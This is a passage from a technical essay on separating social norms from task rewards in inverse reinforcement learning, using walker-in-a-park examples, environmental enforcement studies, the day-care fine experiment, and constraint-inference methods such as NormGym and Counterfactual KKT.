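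If the analyst treats R as the task reward, the mistake will appear only when the norm changes, so transfer tests like those with the maze and the ant will not reveal it. If the park closed one of its paths, both the walker and an agent trained on R would find a new route that still avoided the grass. Success in such a test is evidence that a reward contains no shaping, but the reward may still contain a norm.

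### A norm about actions

Many norms, such as rules against climbing, running or overtaking, concern what people do rather than where they are. The state-only assumption is more useful for these norms because the task reward can no longer reproduce every possible penalty.

Suppose the norm can impose a penalty of any size on any action except a₀, one action in each state that the analyst knows is unpenalised. The grid with 36 cells and four moves then has 36 unknown task rewards and 108 unknown penalties, or 144 unknowns in total. Behaviour determines 108 combinations of these unknowns, so 36 degrees of freedom remain undetermined, one for each state. If the task reward could also depend on the action, 144 would remain undetermined.

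The remaining freedom is the choice of value function. Since a₀ carries no penalty, its total reward is r(s). Subtracting the total reward of another action a gives the penalty on a:

k(s,a) = ln[π(a₀|s)/π(a|s)] + γ (E[V | s,a] − E[V | s,a₀])

The logarithm measures how much rarer a is than the unpenalised action. The other term measures how much better the place is that a leads to. The analyst can choose any V that keeps all the penalties non-negative and calculate an r and a k that fit perfectly. So if the walker seldom takes a side street, either a norm discourages them from using it or they don't much want to be where it goes. (Knowing that a₀ is unpenalised is weaker than knowing its total reward, which would determine V.)

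When both actions lead to the same state, V drops out. If one of the actions is unpenalised, that is then enough to measure the penalty on the other.

### Finding the value function from norm-free choices

When the actions lead to different places, the analyst needs some other way to find V. A second unpenalised action in the same state provides an equation for it. Let a₁ and a₂ be two actions in s that the norm does not penalise. Their long-run values are

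Q(s,a₁) = r(s) + γ E[V | s,a₁]

Q(s,a₂) = r(s) + γ E[V | s,a₂]

The log-odds of the two actions equal the difference between these values, and r(s) cancels:

ln[π(a₁|s)/π(a₂|s)] = γ (E[V | s,a₁] − E[V | s,a₂])

(If the demonstrator's noise had scale β instead of 1, the logarithm would be multiplied by β.) The equation is the same kind that Cao and colleagues use for state-only rewards, but applied only to norm-free choices. The analyst knows every term except V, the value under the total reward, which already includes any penalties the demonstrator expects to incur later.

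These equations determine V up to a constant exactly when constant functions are the only ones with equal expected values under both actions in every norm-free choice. With n states, this takes at least n − 1 equations. If transitions are deterministic, the analyst can check the condition by linking the two destinations of each norm-free choice and seeing whether the links connect all the states. This is the condition for AIRL with the penalised actions left out.

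The formula for k(s,a) then gives the penalties. Adding a constant to V does not change them, because the constant cancels in the difference. The analyst therefore learns the exact size of each penalty, even though the task reward is known only up to a constant.

For example, let γ be 0.9. At one junction, two permitted streets lead to the market and the river, and the walker chooses the market 60% of the time. The market is therefore worth ln(0.6/0.4)/0.9, or about 0.45, more than the river. Elsewhere, a permitted path leads to the river and a private courtyard leads to the market, and the walker takes the path 70% of the time. The log-odds of that choice, ln(0.7/0.3) or about 0.85, understate the penalty on using the courtyard, because the courtyard leads to the better place. The full penalty is 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.45, or about 1.25.

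The method needs at least one norm-free action in each state where the analyst wants to measure penalties. Without one, raising r(s) and every penalty in that state by the same amount would not change behaviour. On the 36-cell grid, separating r from k everywhere therefore takes at least 36 + 35 = 71 norm-free state–action pairs out of 144.

To compare the lawn with the paved yard, the analyst had to assume that the shortcut was worth the same in both places. Using norm-free choices within a single state makes that assumption unnecessary, because r can take a different value in every state. The analyst must instead assume that the demonstrator does not care how they get from one state to the next.

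Sampling errors build up along chains of links. Suppose the walker is equally likely to choose either of two actions at each link, and the analyst sees a thousand choices at each. The estimated difference in value between two states 20 links apart then has a margin of error of about ±0.6. A penalty half the size of the one in the courtyard example could be hard to distinguish from zero if its estimate depends on such a comparison.

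### A gate and a fence

In a variant of the lawn example, the walker can take a path around the lawn, go through an open gate onto it, or climb a low fence next to the gate. The gate and the fence lead to the same spot on the grass. The walker takes the path 80% of the time, the gate 15% and the fence 5%.

Future value cancels between the gate and the fence, so the extra cost of the fence is

ln(0.15/0.05) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

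If the task reward depends only on the state, this reduction in reward can only come from a norm. If the norm doesn't penalise using the gate, the penalty on climbing is 1.10. A thousand walks would be enough to estimate it to within about 0.32. If the norm also penalises using the gate, the penalty on climbing is 1.10 plus the penalty on using the gate.

The walker also prefers the path over the gate, by ln(0.80/0.15), or about 1.67. This difference is ambiguous even if the norm penalises neither action directly, because the path may lead through nicer surroundings or a norm may penalise being on the grass. Under the assumption, the analyst can measure a norm against climbing but not one against standing on the lawn.

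### Actions that are costly in themselves

Suppose there is no norm against climbing and the walker finds it tiring. The task reward for climbing the fence is then 1.10 lower than for using the gate. A state-only task reward cannot represent this difference, so the analyst reports a penalty of 1.10 and fits the three percentages exactly.

The mistake matters if the park announces that climbing is allowed. Removing a penalty of 1.10 would make the fence as popular as the gate, so the analyst expects the fence's share to rise from 5% to about 14%. But it stays at 5%. If a norm accounts for 0.5 of the 1.10 and effort for 0.6, the share rises to about 8%.

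Effort can also hide a norm. For example, say a walker can reach a viewpoint by a steep path open to everyone or by a lift reserved for staff. The effort of climbing lowers the walker's reward by 0.5, and so does the penalty for using the lift. The walker therefore takes each equally often, and an analyst who ignores effort concludes that no norm forbids using the lift. In general, such an analyst measures the penalty on an action plus the effort it takes, minus the effort the norm-free action takes.

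Effort also causes errors elsewhere if the analyst uses the steep path to estimate V. When the walker chooses between that path and a level one, the analyst mistakes the effort of the climb for a lack of interest in the viewpoint. With γ = 0.9, the analyst undervalues the viewpoint by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and this error affects the estimated penalty on any other action that leads there.

Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely satisfy AIRL's assumptions, because utility usually depends on the action. In Rust's classic study of bus maintenance, for instance, a manager decides when to pay for a replacement engine. An analyst who assumed a state-only task reward would mistake the price of the engine for a norm against replacing engines.

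Robotics researchers face a similar trade-off. In *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) recommend state-only rewards for transfer to new environments and action-dependent rewards for imitating an expert efficiently. Fu and colleagues compared the two kinds of reward on four imitation tasks in which the environment stayed the same. The state-only version of AIRL scored lower on all four. The gap was modest on three, but on Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the state-only version scored 892 and the action-dependent version 1,840. The standard reward for that task includes a deduction for the force the agent uses, which may explain part of the gap. An analyst who kept the state-only reward and added a penalty to improve the fit could mistake that deduction for a norm.

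### What counts as part of the state

The analyst could try to allow for effort by including the walker's last action in the state, along with their position. "On the lawn after climbing the fence" and "on the lawn after using the gate" are then different states, so a state-only reward can differ between them. With γ = 0.9, a reward of −1.22 for being on the lawn after climbing lowers the value of climbing the fence by 0.9 × 1.22, or about 1.10.

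This fits the case where climbing is tiring, but it removes the analyst's evidence for a norm. The gate and the fence no longer lead to the same state, so their future values don't cancel. The difference of 1.10 could now come from effort, a norm or both.

If the state includes the previous position and action, assuming that the task reward depends only on the state rules nothing out. The analyst can replace any action-dependent reward r(s,a) with a state-only reward that gives r(s,a)/γ one step later, and behaviour stays the same.

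The shaping ambiguity also returns. Each state now leads only to states that record its own position as the previous one. With deterministic moves, the states on the 36-cell grid therefore form 36 separate linked groups, one for each position. Each group has its own free constant, so there are as many free numbers as with an unrestricted reward.

Assuming that the task reward depends only on the state constrains the reward only if the state leaves out how the demonstrator got there. In a park, the analyst can leave this out by recording only positions. But a robot's state usually includes its joint speeds, which depend on the forces it has just applied, so even a reward that depends only on the state can include some of the penalty for effort.

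## What does it buy to know how violations are punished?

A sanction function specifies the punishment for each violation and the probability that it follows. It turns a norm into an expected penalty:

k(s,a) = p(s,a) × c(s,a)

Here p is the probability that someone detects and punishes the violation, and c is how much reward the demonstrator loses if punished. The demonstrator's behaviour depends on the value of p they expect and on c measured, like every other reward, relative to the noise in their choices.

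Suppose a warden fines the walker for one in ten lawn crossings, and each fine costs the walker 20 units. The expected fine, k, is then 2. Since the walker takes the shortcut 20% of the time, d − k = −1.386, which gives d = 0.61. If the fines end, the walker will take the shortcut 65% of the time. The calculation works for norms about places as well as actions, and the analyst needn't find a choice that the norm doesn't affect.

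### What remains open after subtraction

In a sequential problem, the analyst can take any total reward that fits the demonstrations, such as log π(a|s), and add the known penalty k(s,a). The result is the task reward, up to potential shaping. On the 36-cell grid, this leaves the task reward undetermined in 36 directions instead of 180.

Shaping doesn't matter if the only change is that the norm ends or a different known penalty replaces it, because every task reward that fits the demonstrations then gives the same prediction. It matters if the park closes a path, because that changes the transition law.

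The analyst can also compare policies. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that treating log π as the reward gives the correct difference in long-run total reward between any two policies, because shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy that starts from the same place. Adding a known k to log π gives the same result for the task reward. The analyst can therefore work out how much more task reward one policy brings than another, but not how much either brings.

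The penalty has to be discounted for delay. With γ = 0.9, a fine that arrives ten steps after the violation counts for only 35% of its size. Some punishments also move the demonstrator. If the warden expels walkers from the park, the transition law already includes the expulsion, so an analyst who also included it in k would count it twice. Ending such a norm changes the transition law, so shaping matters again.

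### Knowing an action's whole payoff

Economists more often assume that they know, for each state s, the total reward ρ(s) of one anchor action aₛ, meaning its task reward minus any penalty. By Magnac and Thesmar's anchor-action theorem, the policy, the transition law and the discount factor then determine the total reward of every other action, with no remaining ambiguity from reward shaping.

Kang gives a short proof for ρ = 0, and the same steps work for any known ρ. The log-probability of the anchor action equals its Q-value minus V(s). Writing out the Q-value gives an equation in which V is the only unknown:

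V(s) = ρ(s) − log π(aₛ|s) + γ E[V(s′) | s,aₛ]

This equation has exactly one bounded solution. If two guesses at V differ by at most δ, substituting them into the right-hand side gives results that differ by at most γδ, so repeating the substitution shrinks the difference toward zero. The analyst then puts V into R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)|s,a] to find every other total reward.

The term −log π(aₛ|s) measures how much the other actions add to the value of a state. If the demonstrator rarely takes an action that has zero reward, the other actions must be good. In Rust's study of bus maintenance, the anchor action is replacing the engine, and its cost comes from outside the choice data.

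For example, let γ be 0.9, and suppose a walker can stand still at a gate or step into a private garden. Standing still has a total reward of zero in both places. The walker stands still 50% of the time at the gate and 40% of the time in the garden, so

V(gate) = −ln(0.5)/0.1 = 6.93

V(garden) = −ln(0.4)/0.1 = 9.16

The total reward for stepping into the garden is ln(0.5) + 6.93 − 0.9 × 9.16, or about −2.0. The walker accepts this loss half the time because the garden is a better place to be. The theorem fixes the loss at 2 but doesn't show whether it comes from wet shoes or a norm against trespassing. An analyst who also knows that the expected fine for trespassing is 2 can conclude that the task reward for the step is about zero.

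The two kinds of knowledge support different predictions:

| What the analyst knows | Total reward | Task reward | Behaviour if the norm ends | Behaviour if a path closes and the norm stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action's whole payoff in each state | Exact | Open | Open | Exact |
| The sanction function | Up to shaping | Up to shaping | Exact | Open |
| Both | Exact | Exact | Exact | Exact |

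### Fines in money

Analysts are more likely to know a fine in euros than in the demonstrator's own units. As van der Laan and colleagues note, choices do not separately identify the scale of the reward and the amount of noise. A fine schedule therefore leaves one number unknown, the weight w that a euro carries in the demonstrator's decisions:

k(s,a) = w x(s,a)

where x is the expected fine in euros. In the rank test, the penalty class has a single column, x, instead of 144. But if the task reward can take any form, one direction stays open, because the analyst can raise w and add the same multiple of x to the task reward.

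The analyst can find w if the expected fine varies between choices that have the same task reward. Suppose the expected fine for crossing the lawn is €2 on weekdays and €4 at weekends, and the walker crosses 40% of the time on weekdays and 20% at weekends. The log-odds are −0.405 and −1.386. If the shortcut is worth the same every day, then

w = (−0.405 + 1.386)/(4 − 2) ≈ 0.49

The weekend penalty is therefore about 1.96 and the shortcut is worth about 0.58, or €1.17. Without fines, the walker would cross 64% of the time.

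The estimate is wrong if the walker is in less of a hurry at weekends. If the shortcut is worth 0.5 less then, only 0.48 of the difference in log-odds comes from the fine, so w is 0.24. Ending the fines would then raise weekend crossings to 40%, not 64%. Both this estimate and the original fit the two percentages exactly.

### Where the variation in punishment comes from

An authority may set higher fines where people are more tempted to break the rule. Suppose w is 0.5 and the park sets an expected fine of €2 at a lawn where the shortcut is worth 0.4 and €4 at a lawn where it is worth 1.4. The log-odds are −0.6 at both lawns, so the walker crosses each 35% of the time. An analyst who assumes the two shortcuts are equally valuable would conclude that fines have no effect.

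Something similar happens in environmental enforcement. The economists Kang and Silveira (Karam Kang, not the Kang who proves the anchor-action theorem) model a Californian water regulator that considers what each discharger gains from a violation. They estimate that most of the differences in punishment would remain even if the regulator had the same objectives for every discharger, because the dischargers' private benefits vary so much. Comparing heavily and lightly punished dischargers would therefore mix the effect of punishment with the benefit of polluting. Kang and Silveira identify their model using changes in how California enforced its rules.

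A randomised experiment can vary enforcement independently of temptation. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, assigning the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. An analyst who thought the risk of punishment had doubled would conclude that plants hardly cared about punishment.

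Duflo and colleagues give a different explanation. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the regulator's own inspections. They fitted a model in which the regulator uses a rough signal of each plant's pollution to choose which plants to inspect. Half the plants receive fewer than one of these targeted inspections a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may receive ten. One extra random visit makes little difference to a plant that already gets ten. In simulations, targeted inspections reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones. An analyst therefore needs each plant's probability of detection, for which the average inspection rate is a poor substitute.

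Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018), in the *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”*, describe how they reconstructed what happened after inspections in an experiment covering 960 plants in Gujarat, half of them in the treatment group. The regulator has to document each action it takes. The researchers counted orders to close and disconnections of water or electricity as punishments. They counted letters and threats of closure as warnings because these impose no direct cost. Officials deciding how to respond to an inspection report did not know which group the plant was in. The experiment therefore changed the chance of an inspection without changing how officials responded to what inspectors found.

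The regulator punished plants much less often than they violated the limit. In the year before the experiment, 34% of the control plants had at least one pollution reading above the limit. Control plants averaged 1.22 inspections and 0.075 closure orders, or about one order for every 16 inspections. During the study, the regulator took no further action against control plants in 83% of the rounds in which it could have acted. A reading more than five times the limit lowered that share by about 16 percentage points, so even then the regulator usually did nothing more.

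A single number may also not describe the cost of a punishment. In one case in the records, the regulator inspected a plant in September 2008 and ordered it to close the following January. The plant installed pollution-control equipment 16 days later. After more inspections, the regulator issued another closure order in May and revoked it in June after the plant changed its production process. How much the plant lost depended partly on how quickly it responded.

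Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) study dynamic environmental enforcement in *Escalation of Scrutiny*. If a violation brings closer scrutiny later, its penalty includes the effect on how the regulator treats later violations. An analyst can represent this by adding the plant's violation record to the state. Leaving the record out would make a plant that fears a bad record look like one that gains little from polluting.

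### Beliefs about detection

The walker responds to how likely they think a fine is, which may differ from the official rate. Suppose the warden fines one crossing in ten, but the walker thinks it is one in forty. The expected penalty is then 0.025 × 20 = 0.5, and d = −0.89. If the fines end, the walker will use the grass 29% of the time, not the 65% the analyst predicts.

In the table, a fine costs the walker 20 units, and the walker's belief about detection varies by row. In every row, the walker currently uses the grass 20% of the time. The last column assumes the park doubles the fine and the walker's belief stays the same.

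| Believed chance of a fine | Penalty | Worth of shortcut | On the grass if fines end | On the grass if the fine doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 4 | 2.61 | 93% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 0.61 | 65% | 3% |
| 1 in 40 | 0.5 | −0.89 | 29% | 13% |

The official schedule always points to the middle row. An analyst who underestimates how worried the walker is will underestimate the effect of both changes.

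Variation in fines can help if the walker misjudges every probability by the same factor. If the walker always believes the chance of a fine is a quarter of the official one, the estimated weight on each euro of the official expected fine is also a quarter of the weight on each euro the walker expects to lose. The product of the estimated weight and the official expected fine is still right, and so is the predicted effect of ending the fines. This fails if the walker's beliefs are accurate on the patrolled side of the park but not elsewhere, or if people don't believe the fines have ended and still expect the warden to appear.

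### Disapproval and guilt

An official schedule leaves out glares from other walkers. Suppose these add 0.7 to the expected fine of 2, so the full penalty is 2.7 and the shortcut is worth 1.31. An analyst who counts only the fine still finds d = 0.61, in effect treating the glares as a dislike of crossing grass.

Whether this matters depends on the change the analyst wants to predict. If the park stops issuing fines but people keep glaring, the walker will cross 65% of the time, as the analyst expects. If the disapproval ends too, the walker will cross 79% of the time, more often than the analyst expects. The analyst would also underestimate how often the walker takes an equally valuable shortcut somewhere with no norm.

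Guilt can cause the same problem even when nobody is watching. A walker who has internalised the norm may feel bad about crossing at night, when there is no chance of a fine. Comparing patrolled and unpatrolled hours would identify the effect of the fine but leave the guilt in the estimated task reward. To separate guilt from taste, the analyst would need a choice to which the norm doesn't apply.

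### Fines that change what an act means

All these calculations assume that a fine leaves the other costs and benefits unchanged. In *A Fine Is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) tested whether this holds at ten day-care centres in Haifa. For four weeks, they only recorded how many parents collected their children late. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $3 at the time) for parents who were more than ten minutes late, while the other four did not. Over the following weeks, lateness at the six centres roughly doubled. It stayed high after the fine ended 12 weeks later.

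Suppose a parent was late on 10% of days before the fine and 20% after it. The log-odds of being late rose by 0.81. If nothing else had changed, the fine's penalty would have to be −0.81, meaning the parent enjoyed paying it. The requirement that penalties be non-negative rules this out. More plausibly, the fine replaced some of the guilt or embarrassment about keeping a teacher waiting. If the expected fine lowered the log-odds by 0.5, the reduction in guilt or embarrassment must have raised them by 1.31.

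A smaller effect of this kind would be harder to notice. If a fine costs 0.5 but reduces guilt by 0.3, lateness falls a little and the estimated penalty is 0.2, which has the expected sign and fits the data perfectly. A separate problem is that lateness persisted after the fine was removed, whereas a model with a fixed task reward and a removable fine predicts that parents will return to their old behaviour. Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that parents had come to see late collection as a service they could buy, and kept seeing it that way when its price fell to zero.

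The experiment means that an analyst who knows the exact fine may still not know how much changing it will change the total penalty. It doesn't imply that fines generally backfire, since this fine was small and the parents knew the teachers personally.

### Learning from punishments that others receive

If the data include punishments as well as actions, the analyst can estimate the sanction function. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes simulated agents that learn this way. Each agent sees every punishment in its group and trains a classifier to predict which behaviour the group will punish. The agent receives a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicts the group will punish, and a deduction for punishing anything else.

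In one game, the agents plant berries of three colours, and the berries grow faster when one colour dominates. Half the agents prefer red berries and half prefer green. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour and earned more on average than groups without it. Some of these groups settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred. An observer who saw only the planting might conclude that these agents liked blue berries, but one who also saw the punishments would see that they were following a norm.

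Records of punishment also have gaps and ambiguities. The agents punished each other by firing a beam, but they also used the beam to compete for food, so a hit did not always signal disapproval. In a second game, returns rose and then fell if the classifier kept learning throughout training. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that successful punishment made some behaviour so rare that the classifier lost its ability to classify it. An analyst could have the same trouble with a well-enforced norm, because a rule that nobody breaks leaves no punishments to record.

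In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test whether current AI agents can learn an unfamiliar norm from sanctions. A newcomer with its own task enters a simulated community, such as a café, without being told the local norm. Its reward is the task reward minus a fixed penalty for each sanction, which has the same form as r − k. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary. One might forbid using a certain door, and another might require people to queue in a zigzag. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, everyone sees a red cross next to that agent.

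After 200 steps of interaction, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, did so in 55.3% of episodes in a familiar layout. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, and in 90.7% when Li and colleagues told it the norm. Most of its failures therefore came from not knowing what the community punished.

Sanctions helped the models distinguish norms from habits. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an unrelated habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its success rate stayed at 100% for six of the eight norms. Demonstrations alone could not have shown that the habit wasn't the norm.

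The models learned less from behaviour that went unpunished. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol kept believing that a certain kind of move was forbidden while other agents made 173 such moves without being punished. An analyst estimating a sanction function should count unpunished cases too, because p is the share of violations that lead to punishment.

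Li and colleagues also trained simpler agents by trial and error, with a separate agent for each norm. Each of the two goals in a task was worth 10, a violation cost 20, a collision cost 5 and each step cost 0.1. One violation therefore cancelled the reward for completing the whole task. They compared these agents with others trained without the penalties for violations and collisions. Results are for the familiar layout:

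| Network | Penalties | Task success | Task completed with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | None | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| Simple | Violations and collisions | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Convolutional | None | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Convolutional | Violations and collisions | 16.0% | 12.7% |

The penalties nearly eliminated task success and barely improved compliance. Agents trained with them waited on about 55% of steps, and in about a fifth of episodes they only waited. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents waited to avoid penalized violations. They removed both penalties together, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the effect came from the norm.

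An analyst who knew this sanction function exactly could still misread the agents. A planner that knows the norm can complete every task without breaking it, but the agents had never worked out which moves were safe. If the analyst assumed that they had, their waiting would suggest that the goals were worth very little, although each was worth 10.

### Is a sanction a cost or a signal?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, object to treating sanctions as costs. They argue that people act by completing patterns, in effect predicting what a person like them does in a situation like this, and that a sanction is social information that makes some continuations less likely. People learn from their culture whether a remark or gesture expresses disapproval, so a sanction's force isn't a fixed quantity that an analyst can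 read from a schedule of penalties.

This account explains how sanctions affect people who don't receive them. If someone tells a friend that the prime minister behaved inappropriately, the prime minister may never hear about it, but the friend learns what others expect of a prime minister. Leibo and colleagues also complain that modellers must choose payoffs with little evidence to constrain them, and that small changes in those payoffs can alter the results. The ambiguity between reward and penalty is a clear example of this.

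A defender of the penalty model can reply that k describes choices, whatever psychological mechanism produces them. Suppose a walker crosses the lawn 40% of the time, then hears that a neighbour was fined and starts crossing 20% of the time. The log-odds of crossing fall by 0.98, and the analyst can record this as a 0.98 increase in the penalty, whether the walker calculated a risk or learned what neighbours think. Leibo and colleagues accept that incentives affect behaviour but argue that pattern completion explains the same effects more simply. They don't report an experiment in which the two accounts' predictions differ.

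The reply works for describing behaviour under one norm, but less well for predicting behaviour after the norm changes. The neighbour's fine changed the walker's penalty while the official schedule stayed the same. It could also have changed the walker's tastes, since Leibo and colleagues expect preferences to change with social experience. An analyst who subtracts the old penalty and keeps the old task reward must assume that neither kind of change will happen.

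Suppose the park ends its fines. The penalty model predicts that the walker will cross 65% of the time from then on. If precedent matters as much as Leibo and colleagues think, the walker may keep to the path while most other people do, then start crossing once enough of them cross. The analyst could add other walkers' behaviour to the state, but the schedule of fines doesn't show how much weight to give it.

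## What does it buy to assume that only a few things are penalised?

Most of what a walker could do in a park bothers nobody. An analyst who has no list of fines might therefore assume that only a few things are penalised, and look for the penalty that covers the fewest states or actions. This assumption is called sparsity.

Assuming that only a few things are penalised cannot identify a norm unless the analyst also knows the task reward or at least restricts it. If the task reward can take any form, it can explain every dataset without a penalty. The sparsest penalty is then always zero, and the analyst attributes all avoidance to the demonstrators' preferences.

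Suppose the analyst does know the task reward, and the norm attaches a finite penalty to certain places. If transitions are deterministic and all states are linked, behaviour determines the penalties up to a constant, as it does for state-only rewards. The sparsity assumption is then needed only to fix that constant. Choosing the fewest penalties lowers them all by the same amount until the smallest is zero, which is correct as long as the norm leaves at least one place unpenalised.

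Outright bans are harder to infer. If a walker never enters a walled garden, the data don't show how they would behave inside. A ban on the gate and a ban on everything behind the wall fit the data equally well, so the analyst has to decide how much to forbid.

### Forbidding what the walker was expected to do

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to make this decision by calculation. They assume that the task reward is known and that transitions are deterministic. Under the soft-optimal model, the probability of a whole trajectory ξ is then proportional to exp r(ξ), where r(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward.

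A ban removes every trajectory that breaks it. If those trajectories had total probability q, each remaining one becomes 1/(1 − q) times as likely, because the probabilities must still sum to one. A ban that removed a recorded trajectory would give the data zero probability. The ban that best explains the data therefore removes the most probability without removing any recorded trajectory.

For example, suppose the known reward predicts that a walker will take four routes to the station 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of the time. In ten recorded walks, the walker takes only the last two. Banning the 50% route makes each recorded walk twice as likely, so the whole record becomes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as likely. Banning the 30% route instead would make the record only about 35 times as likely. The method therefore bans the 50% route first. The 30% route then makes up 60% of the remaining probability,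 and the method bans that too.

Every ban on unseen behaviour raises the likelihood of the demonstrations, however slightly, so the calculation has no natural stopping point. If the walker had used the 15% route all ten times, banning the 5% route would raise the probability of each walk from 75% to 100%. But a walker free to use both would still have about a 6% chance of never taking the 5% route in ten walks. As Scobee and Sastry point out, an analyst who allows any set of bans will always end up forbidding every state–action pair that doesn't appear in the demonstrations.

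They avoid this by adding bans one at a time. Each candidate ban forbids a single state, action or feature (a property that some state–action pairs share). At each step, the algorithm adds the candidate that removes the most of the remaining probability. This greedy search may miss the best combination, but they prove that after i steps the chosen bans remove at least 1 − ((i − 1)/i)ⁱ times as much probability as the best i bans would. That fraction is 75% for two bans and never falls below 63%.

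The search stops when the next ban would improve the fit by less than a threshold. Scobee and Sastry measure fit by the KL divergence between the observed and predicted distributions of trajectories, which is zero when they match. A ban that removes a share q of the remaining probability lowers this divergence by −ln(1 − q). With their usual threshold of 0.1, the search therefore leaves out any ban that would remove less than about 9.5% of the remaining probability.

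This also shows how often the method will wrongly infer a ban. A permitted behaviour with a 9.5% share has probability e^(−0.1N) of being absent from N demonstrations, which is 37% for ten demonstrations and about 1 in 22,000 for a hundred. The risk of error is higher than these figures when the method searches over many candidates, since each one might be absent by chance.

### What the method found

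Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid, where the agent travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and lost reward for distance. From 100 demonstrations, the method picked out feature, action and state constraints that matched the true ones. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, a move that hardly any agent with this goal would have made anyway. Even an analyst who knows the reward can't use demonstrations to detect a norm against something nobody wants to do.

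Lowering the threshold increased the share of selected bans that were false, while adding demonstrations reduced it. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the predicted behaviour could match the data closely even though many of the bans were false.

The next experiment used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor divided into cells one foot square. The method found the obstacle in the middle, but it also banned three empty cells. It missed some of the obstacle's cells because the bans it had already chosen made visits to those cells unlikely. A lower threshold would have banned them too, but at the risk of more false bans elsewhere.

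The known reward in this test came from other recordings, in which people crossed the same floor without the obstacle. An analyst studying a norm could get the reward the same way, by recording people before the norm came into force.

The method also requires every demonstration to obey the norm. A single walk across the lawn rules out a ban on crossing it, so the method finds no norm there for the walker who crosses 20% of the time.

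Later work kept the known reward and replaced the list of bans with a neural network. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent that can reach its goal over either of two bridges. The expert takes the longer route because a lion is sitting on the shorter bridge. The simulator contains no lion, but the expert's route earns less reward than the shorter one would, so the network learns to avoid the shorter bridge. Continuous spaces have no cells to count, so the training objective instead penalises the network for every trajectory it rates as less than fully permitted.

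### Looking for better behaviour nearby

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (October 2026) limit the bans differently with *Counterfactual KKT*, their method in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*. An optimal demonstrator passes up reward only when a constraint blocks it, so they look for places where a small change to the demonstration would have earned more reward.

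The method first learns how the environment responds to actions from the demonstrations alone. It then takes 24-step stretches of recorded behaviour, randomly perturbs the actions and simulates the results. If a perturbed version would get more reward than the original, including an estimate of later reward, the method trains a neural network to treat it as forbidden. The network also learns to treat the demonstrations as permitted, in a separate part of the training that uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. These conditions describe how reward, dynamics and constraints must balance at an optimum.

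Zhang and colleagues prove that the first step is sound in an ideal case, where the demonstrator is exactly optimal and the simulation and future values are exact. If a perturbed version earned more without breaking the constraint, the demonstrator could have done better by following it, which contradicts optimality. So any perturbed version that earns more must break the constraint at some step.

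This rule doesn't forbid everything unseen, since it leaves worse behaviour unlabelled. But the proof fails for a noisy demonstrator. The walker at the paved yard keeps to the path 27% of the time, although the shortcut is better and no norm applies. The shortcut looks forbidden when compared with those walks. The walker takes it in the other 73%, which marks it as permitted, so the two parts of the training would conflict.

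In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.71, against 0.43 and 0.38 for two rival methods, even though the rivals also received data that could include violations. However, Zhang and colleagues counted the highest-scoring 15% of positions as forbidden for every method. The comparison therefore tests whether a method finds the right places, but provides little evidence about whether it can determine how much to forbid.

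They also tested the method on five simulated robots, each with a hidden constraint. Compared with the stronger rival, ICSDICE, it reduced violations by between 35% and 97%. All these results use the true task reward. An appendix considers an "unknown" reward, but what it tests is a neural network fitted to the true reward's values. A better version also matches the true reward's slopes, which show how the reward changes with small changes in state or action. The figures are average violations per 1,000 steps, and many of them varied widely between runs:

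| Robot and hidden constraint | True reward | Network fitted to reward values | Network fitted to values and slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed limit | 2.8 | 7.1 | 2.3 |
| Ant, limit on joint speeds | 15.3 | 89.4 | 67.0 |
| Hopper, limit on foot angle | 17.6 | 65.1 | 37.3 |
| Half-Cheetah, no going far backwards | 54.3 | 133.5 | 51.1 |
| Walker, speed limit | 74.3 | 138.0 | 100.2 |

Fitting only the values raised violations on all five tasks. On two of them, the ant with limited joint speeds and the Half-Cheetah, the method then did worse than ICSDICE. An analyst with only demonstrations has neither the values nor the slopes. For example, Half-Cheetah earns reward for speed in either direction but is not allowed to go far backwards. Someone who didn't know the reward could explain its behaviour by a reward for running forwards.

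### Finding norm-free choices by counting

Restricting the form of the task reward can sometimes substitute for knowing it. Suppose a shortcut saves the walker the same amount of time at each of five junctions, so it is worth the same unknown amount d at each. The analyst also assumes that the norm never penalises keeping to the path. The walker takes the shortcut 73% of the time at three junctions and 20% of the time at the other two, which gives log-odds of 1 and −1.386.

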